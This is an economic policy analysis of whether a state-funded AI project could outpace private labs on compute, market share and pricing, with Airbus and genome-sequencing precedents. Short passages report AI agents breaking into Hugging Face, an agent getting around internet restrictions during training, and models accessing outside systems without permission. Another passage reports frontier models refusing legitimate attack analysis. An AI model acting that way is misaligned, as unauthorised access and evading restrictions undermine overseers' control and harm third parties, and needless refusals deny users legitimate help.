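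A workable goal might require the project to be eight months ahead of every listed rival at four quarterly checks in a row. No developer has managed this since GPT-4 led for a year, when there were far fewer serious competitors. If a government decides that this target is too demanding, it should shorten its planned pause rather than ignore the measurement error.

### What lead money can buy

Money buys computing power, and it is easy to calculate how far ahead a larger training run would be in those terms. Epoch AI puts the growth of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations in a training run) at 5 times a year. The months until rivals reach a run of a given size are then:

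months = 12 × ln(size relative to rivals' runs) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

For the runs MacAskill proposes, 3 and 10 times larger than anyone else's, this gives leads of about 8 and 17 months. If growth were fourfold a year, the leads would be about 10 and 20 months. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts growth at 4 to 5 times a year, but warns that there is little data on closed models after early 2025. It also expects the labs' compute growth to slow within a few years unless the whole industry builds much faster. A slowdown would help a rich public project. If growth fell to 2.5 times a year, a run 3 times larger would stay ahead for more than 14 months.

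A compute lead measured in months overstates the capability lead, because developers also find better methods. If, for example, better methods multiply progress by 3 each year on top of fivefold growth in compute, rivals advance by a factor of 15 a year, and a run 3 times larger is worth about 5 months instead of 8. If the project's methods are also six months out of date, as is likely for a new organisation, the lead falls to about two and a half months.

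Larger projects also take longer to build. Epoch's best guess is that every tenfold increase in a developer's computing power adds about a year between planning a model and deploying it. Buying processors takes around half a year, building a data centre one to two years, and building a new chip factory four to five. If a public project had to wait an extra year for its machines, a run 10 times larger would keep only about 5 months of its 17-month lead. The delay can be shorter. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, though public procurement is usually slower.

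The project would also need computing power for experiments and, if it released its models, for users. A project that served the public at cost would have to split its machines between training and these other uses, as the labs do, while one that kept its model to itself could use more of them for training.

### Epoch's estimate for a national project

*How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, July 2025) estimates how large a training run the United States could mount if it funded AI on the scale of the Apollo programme. It assumes spending of $244 billion a year, the same share of the economy that NASA received at its peak, and a training run of 100 days. On these assumptions, the project could carry out a run of 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027, about two years earlier than otherwise expected. That is 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. The paper also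 finds that supplying the 7.4 gigawatts of electricity needed would not be the main obstacle.

The estimate is now mostly of historical interest. Epoch's newer analysis puts worldwide capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year, about four times the budget that seemed extraordinary in 2025. That budget would still be large compared with a single lab's, since OpenAI's president has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Having five times a rival's computing power amounts to a lead of about a year at current growth, before the deductions above. Spending the whole budget at once would also drive up the price of chips, which Berg and Ho acknowledge but leave out of their figures.

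They also assumed that the government would bring most private computing power into the project. They estimated that this step, with little other help, would speed up the growth of training runs by about a year. But a project that takes over its rivals' computers has absorbed those rivals, so we can learn little from this estimate about whether it could beat labs that kept theirs.

A public project could buy some computing power without taking it from the frontier labs. Epoch estimates that the five developers with the most compute together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI used 10 to 15%, equivalent to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 processors. In principle, a public project could have matched OpenAI's compute by renting what those five weren't using. This is getting harder because OpenAI and Anthropic have been expanding faster than the industry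 as a whole, and prices for rented processors have risen by around 30% this year.

### Copying and distillation

A project that shares its model helps its rivals catch up. The main technique is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A rival lab sends the leading model many questions, keeps the useful answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. The rival pays only for the queries and the training, not for the experiments and failed attempts that the leader paid for when building its model.

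If a project publishes its model's weights, rivals can query the model without limit or continue training from the weights. On the day of publication, the project's lead over any lab willing to do this shrinks to whatever it has not yet released. A project that wants to publish its weights and keep a lead therefore has to delay publication. If it publishes each model six months after finishing it, labs that copy the model will start about six months behind.

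A project that only sells access can guard against unauthorised distillation by capping queries, closing suspicious accounts and hiding the model's reasoning. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi reports that OpenAI strengthened its protections against distillation for its newest models. Wide use makes distillation harder to prevent, because a competitor's queries are difficult to pick out among those of millions of customers.

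Nobody has measured how many months distillation takes off a lead. DeepSeek's R1 got close to o1 within five weeks, but the scores can't show how much of that progress came from copying outputs, from knowing that the approach worked, or from DeepSeek's own research. A lab that only imitates will tend to stay behind the model it copies, but a well-funded frontier lab can use distillation to catch up and its own research to move ahead.

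Copying may also make rivals look closer than they are. Epoch says open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. A public project should therefore keep some of its tests secret. It could also keep its best model secret, which would protect its lead better than any limit on queries. But the private labs would then keep the customers whose payments help them catch up.

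## Measuring market share

To win the market, a public project's models have to do more work than all the private labs' models combined. Nobody can measure work directly, so a government has to measure the amount of text the models process, the money customers spend, or the number of people or firms that use them instead. The choice matters because a developer can come first by one measure and have almost no share by another.

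### Text processed and money spent

Developers usually measure use in tokens, the short pieces of text (often parts of words) that a language model reads and writes. Vercel, an American web hosting company, runs the AI Gateway, a service through which other companies' software sends requests to models from many labs. In August 2026, open-weight models processed 56% of the gateway's tokens but accounted for only 14% of spending, according to TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. Anthropic took 64% of the spending. Whether open models or Anthropic appeared to lead the market therefore depended on whether one counted tokens or money.

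The difference comes from price, since on these figures a token from an open-weight model cost about an eighth as much as one from a closed model. The table shows how both shares grew during the year. The June figures come from Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index July 2026* (2026), the July ones from Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), and the September ones from an investment newsletter, Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*.

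| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| June | 29% | under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |
| September | 71% | 23% |

Shares of spending can also change quickly. Vercel's November report put Anthropic's share at about 32%, half its December level, according to Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel*. Since Anthropic had held at least 61% every month through August, nearly all of the drop must have come in the following two months. Vercel sometimes revises its method, which may explain part of the drop.

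Vercel values every request at the lab's list price, so its spending figures don't account for discounts. Its July figures for open-weight models include only four Chinese labs that serve their own models: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. If a European public project published its weights and left other companies to run the model, this method would not count its usage.

Tokens are also a poor unit of work. Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched in July, used about twelve times as many tokens per request as its predecessor, partly because customers gave it longer jobs. A model that needs more tokens to reach the same answer gains token share without being more useful. Where possible, a government should count completed tasks instead.

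OpenRouter, which also passes requests to many models, has a similar split between volume and revenue. In July its customers sent 5.3 trillion tokens a week through DeepSeek's V4 Flash and just over 2 trillion through Anthropic's Opus 4.8, according to Begeek's *Anthropic garde la main sur l'argent de l'IA*. Begeek puts the average price per million tokens at about €1 for Opus and a few cents for V4 Flash. If V4 Flash's price was five cents, it would have brought in about €265,000 a week, compared with more than €2 million for Opus.

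Most OpenRouter usage doesn't need the best model. The venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) calculates that 84% of the platform's tokens go to models below the state of the art. The six models that carry most of the traffic deliver about 77% of frontier performance at 2.5% of the price of Claude Fable 5. Chinese labs have gained the most from this. Their open-weight models had 1.2% of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2024, and by April 2026 Chinese labs had more than 45% of the weekly volume, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*.

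Neither gateway represents the whole market. Their customers are mostly developers who have chosen a tool that makes switching easy. The figures exclude people who subscribe to ChatGPT, companies that buy directly from a lab, and hospitals or universities that run an open-weight model on their own machines. Tunguz notes that open models still account for only a fraction of all use.

### Users and firms

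Counting customers changes the ranking again. Vercel's *AI model leaderboards* (2026) rank models by the share of the gateway's teams that used them between mid-August and mid-November. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 15.8% of teams and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna 11.6%. No model from the four Chinese labs made the top ten, although their models processed most of the tokens for at least part of that period. A fairly small number of teams probably send them very large amounts of text. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) supports this explanation, reporting that only about one in eight of the gateway's enterprise customers was running an open-weight model in June.

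A team can use a model without depending on it. Sonnet 5.5 was the main model by token volume for only 6.9% of teams, fewer than half of the teams that used it.

Ramp, which provides company cards and expense software, can see what American businesses pay for. Its *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* reports that in September 2026, 43.8% of its customers paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI, and 55.9% paid for any AI at all. The two labs' shares add up to 84.4%, so at least 28.5% of customers paid both. A public project could likewise sign up half of all businesses without either lab losing a customer.

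This is roughly what has happened with open models so far. Ramp tracks businesses that pay for model-serving platforms, which offer open-source and Chinese models among others. These businesses made up 4.5% of AI-spending businesses in January and 6.1% in July, according to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026). Ramp's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) reports that 96.4% of them also used OpenAI or Anthropic in June. Their median AI spending that month was $248 per employee, compared with $10.59 for all AI-spending businesses. Ramp concludes that cheap models may be helping these firms do more with AI rather than spend less on it.

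Counting firms also gives a bakery the same weight as a bank. Ramp has found that 1% of firms account for 80% of the spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, so a public project could win over the other 99% and leave most of the labs' business income untouched.

### What studies of demand have found

The most detailed study of how companies buy AI models is *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), by economists from MIT, Boston University and Microsoft. They compared prices, use and model quality using records of requests from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud, and found that open-source models cost about 90% less than closed models of the same measured intelligence.

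Even so, open-source models' share of tokens stayed below 30% in their data. In *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, whoisnnamdi cites this as evidence that buyers care about much more than intelligence. The Vercel and OpenRouter figures for 2026 are well above that. Customers' reasons for staying with closed models in 2025 have weakened, perhaps because open models now trail by only a few months.

Demirer and colleagues also made a preliminary estimate that the short-run price elasticity of use is just above one, which means that a 10% price cut raises use by slightly more than 10%. If the elasticity is 1.1, halving the price multiplies use by 2.14 and raises total spending by only 7%. A public project that sharply cut the price of some kind of work would therefore attract a lot of new use and gain token share much faster than it took business from the labs.

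Customers also respond to lower prices by moving to better models. asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger* quotes the later journal version of the study, which reports that the token-weighted median intelligence score of the models in use rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025. This helps labs that stay ahead on quality. A project that offered last year's capability very cheaply might still lose its users to newer, better models.

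The evidence on switching is mixed. In a 2025 survey of 150 technical leaders by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, only 11% of teams had changed supplier within a year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier (*Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*, 2025). On Vercel's gateway, six in ten of the teams that switched models in late 2026 also switched labs, but Clubic rightly points out that the gateway's main attraction is how easily customers can switch. The whole market probably lies between the two. Even large customers don't seem to be locked in to one supplier, since businesses negotiating contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic tell Ramp that the customer has the stronger position.

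Demirer and colleagues found that more firms were using multiple models over time, but that most still concentrated their use on one. They think firms are trying out alternatives rather than relying on several models permanently. In Vercel's *AI Gateway production index*, by contrast, high-volume workloads use more than 30 models on average. A project should therefore check whether customers use its model for their main work or are only testing it.

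Share also has to be measured often. Vercel estimates that a model's use peaks within four weeks of launch and then halves about every six weeks, according to TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* (2026). At that rate, use would fall to about 5% of its peak after six months. A public project that released one model a year could therefore lead the market soon after a release but lose almost all of its share before the next one.

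### The private revenue a project removes

If a project gives its model away, neither its revenue nor its share of use shows whether it is hurting the labs. The better measure is how much revenue the labs lose because of the project, which is the difference between what they would have earned without it and what they actually earn.

Suppose private labs sell 100 million batches of text a year at €5 each, for a total of €500 million, and a public project then releases a free model. In one scenario, people use it for 150 million batches of new work that they would never have paid for. The project has 60% of all use, and the labs lose no revenue. In another, 60 million batches move from the labs to the public model, and the labs cut their price to €4 to keep the other 40 million. The project again has 60% of all use, but the labs' revenue falls by €340 million, to €160 million. They lose €300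 million from customers who left and €40 million from lower prices for those who stayed.

The lost revenue overstates the damage to the labs' budgets, because they no longer pay to run the models for customers who left. If running a batch costs €2, the labs had €300 million left for training and other costs before the release and €80 million afterwards. They have lost €220 million that could have paid for the next model.

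Nobody can observe what the labs would have earned without the project. Comparing their revenue before and after the release would mislead, because the industry is changing so fast. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that Anthropic's revenue grew by 145% in the second quarter of 2026 and 45% in the third. At either rate, a public project could take a fifth of the revenue that a lab would otherwise have had, and the lab would still grow. A lab's growth could also slow for unrelated reasons, such as the price cuts that OpenAI made in July and Anthropic made in September.

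A government could get a much better estimate by releasing the model in stages. If businesses in some countries got access three months before similar businesses elsewhere, economists could compare what the two groups spent on private models during those months. This works best when the project sells access, because once it publishes the weights, anyone can use them and there is no comparison group.

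Revenue removed from private labs isn't the right measure for every purpose. If a government wants affordable access, 150 million batches of new work are a success even if the labs lose no revenue.

### When a worse private model still sells

Suppose a user values each unit of quality at v, measured in euros per batch of text. The benefit of a model to that user is v times its quality, minus its price. If the public model is better, a private model sells only when:

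private price < public price − v × (public quality − private quality)

Suppose a public model costs €4 a batch and is 10 points better than the best private one. A translation agency that values each point at €0.20 would buy the private model only if it cost less than €2. An engineering firm that values each point at €0.50 would use the private model only if the lab paid it more than €1 a batch. A company that only sorts invoices gets nothing from the extra quality and would take the private model at any price under €4.

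If the private model costs €1 a batch to run, the lab can earn up to €3 a batch from the invoice company and €1 from the translators, but nothing from the engineers. A public project that led on quality and released its model at cost would therefore push private labs towards the cheap end of the market, which Vercel says has the least money. The project could compete there too by adding a small, cheap model.

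The same condition applies when the public model is worse than the private ones. If it costs €1 and is 10 points behind, a lab can charge the translators up to €3 and the engineers up to €6, but has to charge the invoice company less than €1. Vercel observed a similar market in 2026, with open-weight models in the public project's place. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* reaches the same result with a pricing model in which users who gain little from quality take the cheap open model, while those who gain a lot stay with the premium one. The premium supplier's best response is to cut prices for the users in between.

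Anthropic has done something similar. TechCentral.ie reports that when Anthropic offered Opus 5 in August at roughly half the price of Fable 5, nine in ten teams using Fable 5 on Vercel's gateway reduced their use of it, and more of them moved to Opus 5 than to any other model. Anthropic earned less per token but kept much of the usage. A public project that took only the middle of the market should expect the labs to respond similarly.

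The formula simplifies how people value quality. A programmer may gain nothing from nine extra points and a great deal from the tenth, if the tenth is needed to fix a particular fault. The formula also considers only quality and price. If a user would pay an extra amount s for other advantages of the private model, the lab can charge s more. In the first example, if the engineering firm would pay €3 a batch to keep a private coding tool that its staff already know, the most the lab can charge rises from −€1 to €2, so it can sell to the firm again.

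### What leaves private labs room

A low price doesn't help customers who can't get access to the model. Governments are considering giving EFAI less than 1% of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025. A project of that size would have to ration its model or let other companies run it. Users who can't wait would go back to the labs and might stay there. Vercel reports that when Anthropic's Fable 5 came back in July after its suspension, its traffic on the gateway recovered to almost exactly its earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it that month were new to it.

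Customers also leave when a model refuses to help them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and Hugging Face's staff asked frontier models to help analyse the attack. The models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the team completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it ran on its own servers, according to the Manhattan Institute. Governments would face strong political pressure to make a public model cautious, especially about security and medicine, and the model could lose users to less restrictive competitors when it refused legitimate requests.

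A public model sold at its running cost could still be expensive. On Vercel's gateway, V4 Flash costs about a sixteenth of the average price per token, and OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano about a sixth. Even if the government wrote off all training costs, a very large public model might cost more per token to run than these small models charge. There is considerable demand for cheap models, since GPT-5-Nano accounted for 85% of the volume that OpenAI gained on the gateway in July.

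Many customers buy a product of which the model is only one part. Labs build coding tools and chatbots, and Google can put its models into its search engine and office software. Ramp expects OpenAI and Anthropic to use their advantages in distribution, products and trust against cheaper Chinese models, and they could do the same against a public project. A laboratory of researchers would struggle to respond unless it worked with companies that build such products.

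Finally, some customers won't want a government as their supplier. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, notes that Chinese law obliges companies to cooperate with the state's intelligence work and that users can't verify how a lab trained its model. It also says there is no public evidence that the Chinese state has planted a backdoor in a model. Foreign companies could have the same worries about a European or American public model, and some citizens may not want their own government to see their questions. Open weights would help with privacy, because people could run the model without sending their data to the state. But the growth of Chinese models shows that, for a great deal of routine work, customers will use a model they distrust if the price is low enough.

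### What happened with Airbus

In 1970, France and West Germany set up Airbus, the namesake of the "Airbus for AI" proposals. Spain and Britain joined later. The governments lent Airbus money to develop aircraft, and it was to repay the loans from sales. If an aircraft sold badly, taxpayers bore much of the loss. The governments therefore carried part of the development cost, which is comparable to the cost of training a model, but Airbus still charged for its planes.

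Airbus's first aircraft, the A300, entered service in 1974 and sold poorly at first. In 1977 Airbus lent four to the American carrier Eastern Air Lines for six months at almost no charge, and Eastern ordered 23 the following year. The smaller A320, which competed with Boeing's best-selling 737, followed in 1988. In 2003, 29 years after the A300 entered service, Airbus had about half the market and delivered more airliners than Boeing for the first time, 305 against 281.

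Two of the three large American manufacturers left the market during that time. Lockheed decided in 1981 to stop making its only jet airliner, the TriStar, after heavy losses. McDonnell Douglas merged with Boeing in 1997, and Boeing soon stopped making most of the McDonnell Douglas airliners. Airbus contributed to both exits but was not the only cause. The TriStar had also competed with McDonnell Douglas's very similar DC-10, and McDonnell Douglas later spent too little on new designs to keep up with Airbus or Boeing.

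Boeing, the strongest of the three, stayed in the market. Its 747 had no competitor of similar size until the Airbus A380 entered service in 2007, and it had a large military business. Airlines that already flew Boeings would have had to retrain pilots and mechanics to switch. This advantage corresponds to s in the pricing condition. Many of these airlines also wanted two manufacturers to bargain with. A government trying to drive out every private lab would face the same problem, since customers have good reason to keep a second supplier in business.

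Airbus couldn't have supplied the whole market because expanding a factory takes years, and airlines that didn't want to wait could buy from Boeing. Copying an open-weight model costs almost nothing, but the processors to run it are scarce. If a public project couldn't get enough of them, private labs could meet the remaining demand.

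## Telling whether private labs have stopped frontier training

A government that wants private labs to stop frontier training needs to be able to tell whether they have, usually from outside the companies. This is harder than it was with Lockheed's exit from airliners, which the company announced and which everyone could see once the factory stopped producing them. An AI lab can stop frontier training without telling anyone, or keep training and release nothing.

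### Five situations that look alike

| What the lab is doing | What an outsider could see | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Exit: it has given up frontier training for good | The people who train large models leave, and the lab stops renting or buying large amounts of computing power | Old models stay on sale, and managers may deny the change to protect hiring and fundraising |
| Temporary pause | The company announces it, or there is a gap between releases, while staff and machines stay | Models that the lab finished earlier can come out during the pause |
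| Following at a distance: it trains general models but only aims for the level the leaders reached months ago | Regular releases that score well below the best | A lab that is trying to catch up and failing produces the same scores |
| Tuning other developers' models | Small computing bills, and documents that name the original model | The tuned model carries the company's own name and may come first on a specialised test |
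| Training for internal use only | Chip purchases and hiring continue without new products | Anyone who only watches releases will think the lab has exited |

A lab that follows the frontier at a distance is the hardest case to classify, because whether it has stopped frontier training depends on its intent. It has stopped if it only wants to match last year's models, but not if it is trying and failing to match the best ones. Outsiders can't observe intent, but they can sometimes estimate the size of training runs. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fivefold each year, and at that rate a lab that kept repeating its last run would fall to a tenth of the largest run in about 17 months. A government could reasonably presume that a lab has exited if it has done no run above a tenth of the largest known one for 18 months. This rule will sometimes be wrong, because a lab with unusually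 good methods can train a strong model with a small run, and estimates for closed models are poor. The government should also check the lab's staff and computing power.

Large purchases of computing power are often visible because the seller has reasons to publicise them. In June 2026 the start-up Reflection AI agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month for Nvidia processors, according to International Business Times UK's *Another AI Firm Is Paying SpaceX $6.3B for Nvidia Compute* (2026). Such a contract shows that a lab can afford large training runs, but not that it is doing them, because it could use the same processors to run models for customers.

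Company filings are more reliable but come late, and only some companies have to publish them. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026, and its prospectus reported $8.95 billion of computing and infrastructure costs for the first half of the year, according to The Indian Express (2026). Such a figure can't show whether a lab is still doing frontier training unless the company separates training costs from the cost of running its models.

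Hiring may be the best early sign that a lab has stopped frontier training. Vibhu Mittal, the chief technology officer of the start-up Inflection, recalls that job applicants wanted to know how many GPUs the company had before accepting an offer (Mittal 2025, in *Little by Little, a Little Becomes a Lot*). A lab that gives up large training runs will struggle to keep the people who train large models, because they want large machines to train them on.

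The end of a product is much weaker evidence that a lab has stopped frontier training. OpenAI shut down its video generator in 2026, but its president, Greg Brockman, told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the company was concentrating on its text models and expected much better ones that year. The absence of a public release is no better as evidence. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026) reports that OpenAI already had GPT-5.6 when the White House asked it to delay the public release in June.

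### Three American start-ups that stopped in 2024

Inflection built a chatbot called Pi on its own models and had raised $1.525 billion, according to VentureBeat. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its three founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, along with about 70 employees. It also paid Inflection about $650 million, largely to compensate the start-up's investors, according to Observer's *Inflection AI’s Second Act With CEO Sean White* (2026).

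Outsiders took much longer to learn what had happened to Inflection's training. A year after the deal, its new chief executive, Sean White, told Tech Brew that the company would not join the race to build systems with 500,000 or a million GPUs, and he called the pursuit of AGI a distraction (*Inflection’s CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year*, 2025). But in the same interview, he counted Inflection among seven leading developers of frontier models and said its new models were larger than its old ones. Mittal wrote that the company had resumed training, starting with smaller models for businesses. Inflection had probably given up frontier training by then, but White's statements could support either conclusion.

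By July 2026, Pi ran on what Inflection AI (2026) called "custom fine-tuned models", which could mean fine-tuned versions of its own models or of another developer's. In August, the company had about 60 employees and had raised no new money.

Adept, which built agents to operate office software, stopped frontier training in June 2024. Bloomberg's *Amazon Hires Top Executives From AI Startup Adept for AGI Team* (2024) reports that Amazon hired chief executive David Luan, four other founders and some of their colleagues, and licensed Adept's technology. In a statement quoted by GeekWire, Adept said its original plan would have required "spending significant attention on fundraising for our foundation models". *Amazon Onboards Adept* reports that it had also explored a sale to several companies, including Meta. Adept said it would continue working on agents and run them on its existing models.

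The remaining employees kept the company going, but Luan continued his work at Amazon. He led a new research lab there, which released a model for browser agents in March 2025. *Head of Amazon’s AGI lab is leaving* (2026) reports that he has since decided to leave Amazon too.

Character.AI, whose users chat with fictional or famous characters, is the clearest of the three cases because two chief executives said a year apart that it had stopped frontier training, and the company named the models that replaced its own. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, went to Google in August 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion deal. According to EM360Tech, the interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, told the Financial Times that frontier training had become "insanely expensive" and was extremely hard to finance even for a very well-funded start-up. The company had raised only $193 million before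 the deal, according to *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*, and planned to use open models such as Meta's Llama 3.1. In 2025 Perella's successor confirmed the change, telling Wired, "We are no longer doing that." Futurism reported that the company now relied on Llama and DeepSeek.

### 01.AI and Baichuan

01.AI, one of six Chinese start-ups that the press called "AI tigers", is often said to have given up the model race because of DeepSeek. Stanciuc (2026), in *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure*, writes that its founder conceded the race after DeepSeek. The dates only partly support this. In mid-December 2024, 01.AI told its pre-training team, which ran the first and usually most expensive stage of training, that the team would be reassigned, according to KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI’s pivot* (2025). By the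 end of December, members of the team had offers from Alibaba, an investor in 01.AI. DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it famous, on 20 January 2025.

R1 therefore can't have started the retreat, but other cheap open models, including DeepSeek's earlier ones, may well have. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder, said in a January interview reposted by Longport that no company should be obsessed with pre-training once its results no longer beat open-source models. His other reason was that he thought only technology giants could afford to train the largest models. In June 2026 he said in *对话李开复* (宋, 2026) that the company had based the decision on how much money it would need to come first and how likely it was to succeed.

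Lee's public statements at the time were a poor guide to whether 01.AI had stopped frontier training. In October 2024 he told TMTPost (2024) that companies would not abandon pre-training, although he expected fewer of them to do it. When reports spread the following January that 01.AI had sold its teams to Alibaba, he called them completely false, according to TechNode (2025). Yicai Global's *Kai-Fu Lee Denies Report His 01.AI Startup Plans to Sell Pre-Training Team* cited sources who described an agreed price for about 60 people. Whether or not money changed hands, the people who trained 01.AI's largest models were moving to Alibaba. Lee confirmed the reassignment in an interview with the Chinese news outlet 36Kr, which KrASIA published in English, and said that any future model would be no larger than Yi-Lightning, which the company had released in 2024.

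01.AI now tunes open models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai for businesses. It has about 240 employees and hopes to list its shares in Hong Kong in 2027, according to Inc. Russia (2026). Leaving the race to train frontier models seems to have helped its business. By June 2026 it had signed contracts worth 1.5 billion yuan for the year, three times its orders for all of 2025.

Baichuan's exit is harder to date. In March 2025 it dismissed its financial services team and said it wanted to concentrate on medicine, according to The Star's *Open-source models and fresh funding* (2025). Its medical business was still tiny. By late March, its assistant for paediatricians had been used in only around ten consultations (The Wire China, 2025). But the move into medicine doesn't show that Baichuan had stopped training models, and early that year it had presented a medical model trained from scratch on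 20 trillion tokens, including general text.

Baichuan released its next medical model, *Baichuan-M2*, in August after "months of silence" (Zhang, 2025, *China's Baichuan Intelligence Launches Medical AI Model That Outperforms OpenAI*). The model was a tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, so for its main product Baichuan had switched from training its own model to adapting another company's. During those months, nobody outside the company could have known whether it had paused, had quit or was preparing something large.

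### What made them stop

| Company | A better rival | A cheaper or free rival | Lack of money | Staff leaving for a larger company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Possible | Little evidence | Probably contributed | Main cause |
| Adept | Little evidence | Little evidence | Main stated cause | Contributed |
| Character.AI | Possible | Contributed | Main stated cause | Contributed |
| 01.AI | Contributed | Contributed | Main stated cause | Followed the decision |
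| Baichuan | Probable | Probable | Unclear | Little evidence |

The table's entry for Baichuan relies mostly on a Financial Times report, which OODA Loop summarised in *Chinese AI start-ups overhaul business models after DeepSeek’s success*. In the report, people close to several Chinese start-ups linked the companies' changes of strategy to DeepSeek.

Lack of money comes up most often, but it is partly a result of the other causes. KrASIA (2024) describes a Chinese start-up whose client cut its offer by 90% after Meta released Llama 2 for free. An investor also said start-ups would have to match OpenAI's o1 to interest the market. A company in that position runs out of money because its rivals are better or cheaper, even if its managers mention only the cost of training.

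The same pressures did not drive every lab out. Moonshot, another of the six tigers, cut its marketing budget to concentrate on training, and in July 2026 it released Kimi K3, then the best open-weight model. Z.ai and MiniMax also kept training, and both went public in 2026. Lee had predicted in March 2025 that only DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance would survive in China, according to Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Sees Handful of Models Surviving US, China Shakeout* (2025). He had just taken his own company out of frontier training and still misjudged his competitors, so a government should be cautious about predicting who will leave.

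The five start-ups, which were picked because they stopped frontier training, also provide little evidence about the largest labs. Everything Inflection had raised by March 2024 would have covered about a sixth of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs for the first half of 2026. Google can pay for training out of its advertising income. The cases show how a company stops when it can't finance its next model, but not what would make a company with enough money stop.

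These exits show that a lab's exit need not reduce frontier training overall. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Alibaba took on many of the people who had trained models at four of the five companies. If a public project drove out weaker labs, the stronger ones might gain more than the project did, unless the project hired those people first. A strong open-weight model would probably speed up such exits, because it takes business from small labs and gives them something to build on once they stop training.

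### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted training in 2026, but not because a rival had beaten them. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company stopped part of the training of its newest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). In late September it announced a broader pause for its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

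Anthropic suspended some cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training after four of its models accessed outside companies' systems without permission during tests. This happened because a testing environment that should have been closed was connected to the internet. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic separately delayed the start of training for a new model by more than a month to better protect its technology from theft.

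Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, and it had signed long-term contracts for far more computing power. A lab in that position has strong reason to resume training once it has the safeguards. 01.AI, by contrast, stopped because it thought the next large model would not be profitable, and better security would not have changed that.

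Someone tracking only releases would have missed these pauses, because Anthropic released new models in September and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI could have done much of the work on Astra before the pause, so its release doesn't prove when training resumed. A public project that kept training during those weeks could have gained real ground on both labs, but its managers would have been wrong to report that the labs were giving up.

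### The Human Genome Project and Celera

The closest historical case of a public project racing a private company is the effort to sequence the human genome, the roughly three billion chemical "letters" in human DNA. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 and was planned to take 15 years and cost about $3 billion. The US government paid for most of the American work, and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, funded the main British centre. By early 1998 the project had sequenced only a few percent of the genome.

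In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer announced that they would form a company to sequence the human genome in three years for up to $300 million. The company, soon named Celera, had hundreds of new sequencing machines and a faster method. The public project mapped large pieces of DNA, then sequenced them one at a time. Celera broke up the whole genome at once, sequenced the fragments and used computers to put them back in order. It planned to sell subscriptions to its database and to patent some genes.

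The public project sped up. Within days the Wellcome Trust roughly doubled its funding for the British centre so that the centre could sequence a third of the genome. That autumn the project moved its finishing date from 2005 to 2003 and promised a rough draft by the end of 2001. In March 1999 it moved the draft up to the spring of 2000 and concentrated the work in a few large centres.

It also kept giving away its results. The public laboratories put new stretches of sequence online within 24 hours for anyone to use, under rules they had agreed in Bermuda in 1996. This made it harder for a company to patent or sell the same information. The releases also helped Celera, which downloaded the public data and combined it with its own. Celera had planned to read each part of the genome about ten times to avoid errors, but with the public data available it stopped at about five.

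The two sides discussed working together, but the talks collapsed in early March 2000, mainly over how freely others could use the combined data. On 14 March President Bill Clinton and Prime Minister Tony Blair said that scientists everywhere should have free access to the raw sequence. Investors feared new limits on gene patents, and Celera's shares fell by about a fifth that day. Officials quickly explained that patent law would not change. The technology market had peaked four days earlier and was starting to collapse, so the statement caused only part of the losses that followed. The fall did not stop Celera's work, because the company had raised more than $900 million by selling new shares about two weeks earlier.

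On 26 June 2000, Clinton stood with Venter and Francis Collins, the leader of the American public effort, at the White House and announced that both sides had completed a draft. The two sides published separate papers in February 2001. Scientists from the public project argued that Celera could not have assembled its version so well without their data, but Celera disputed this.

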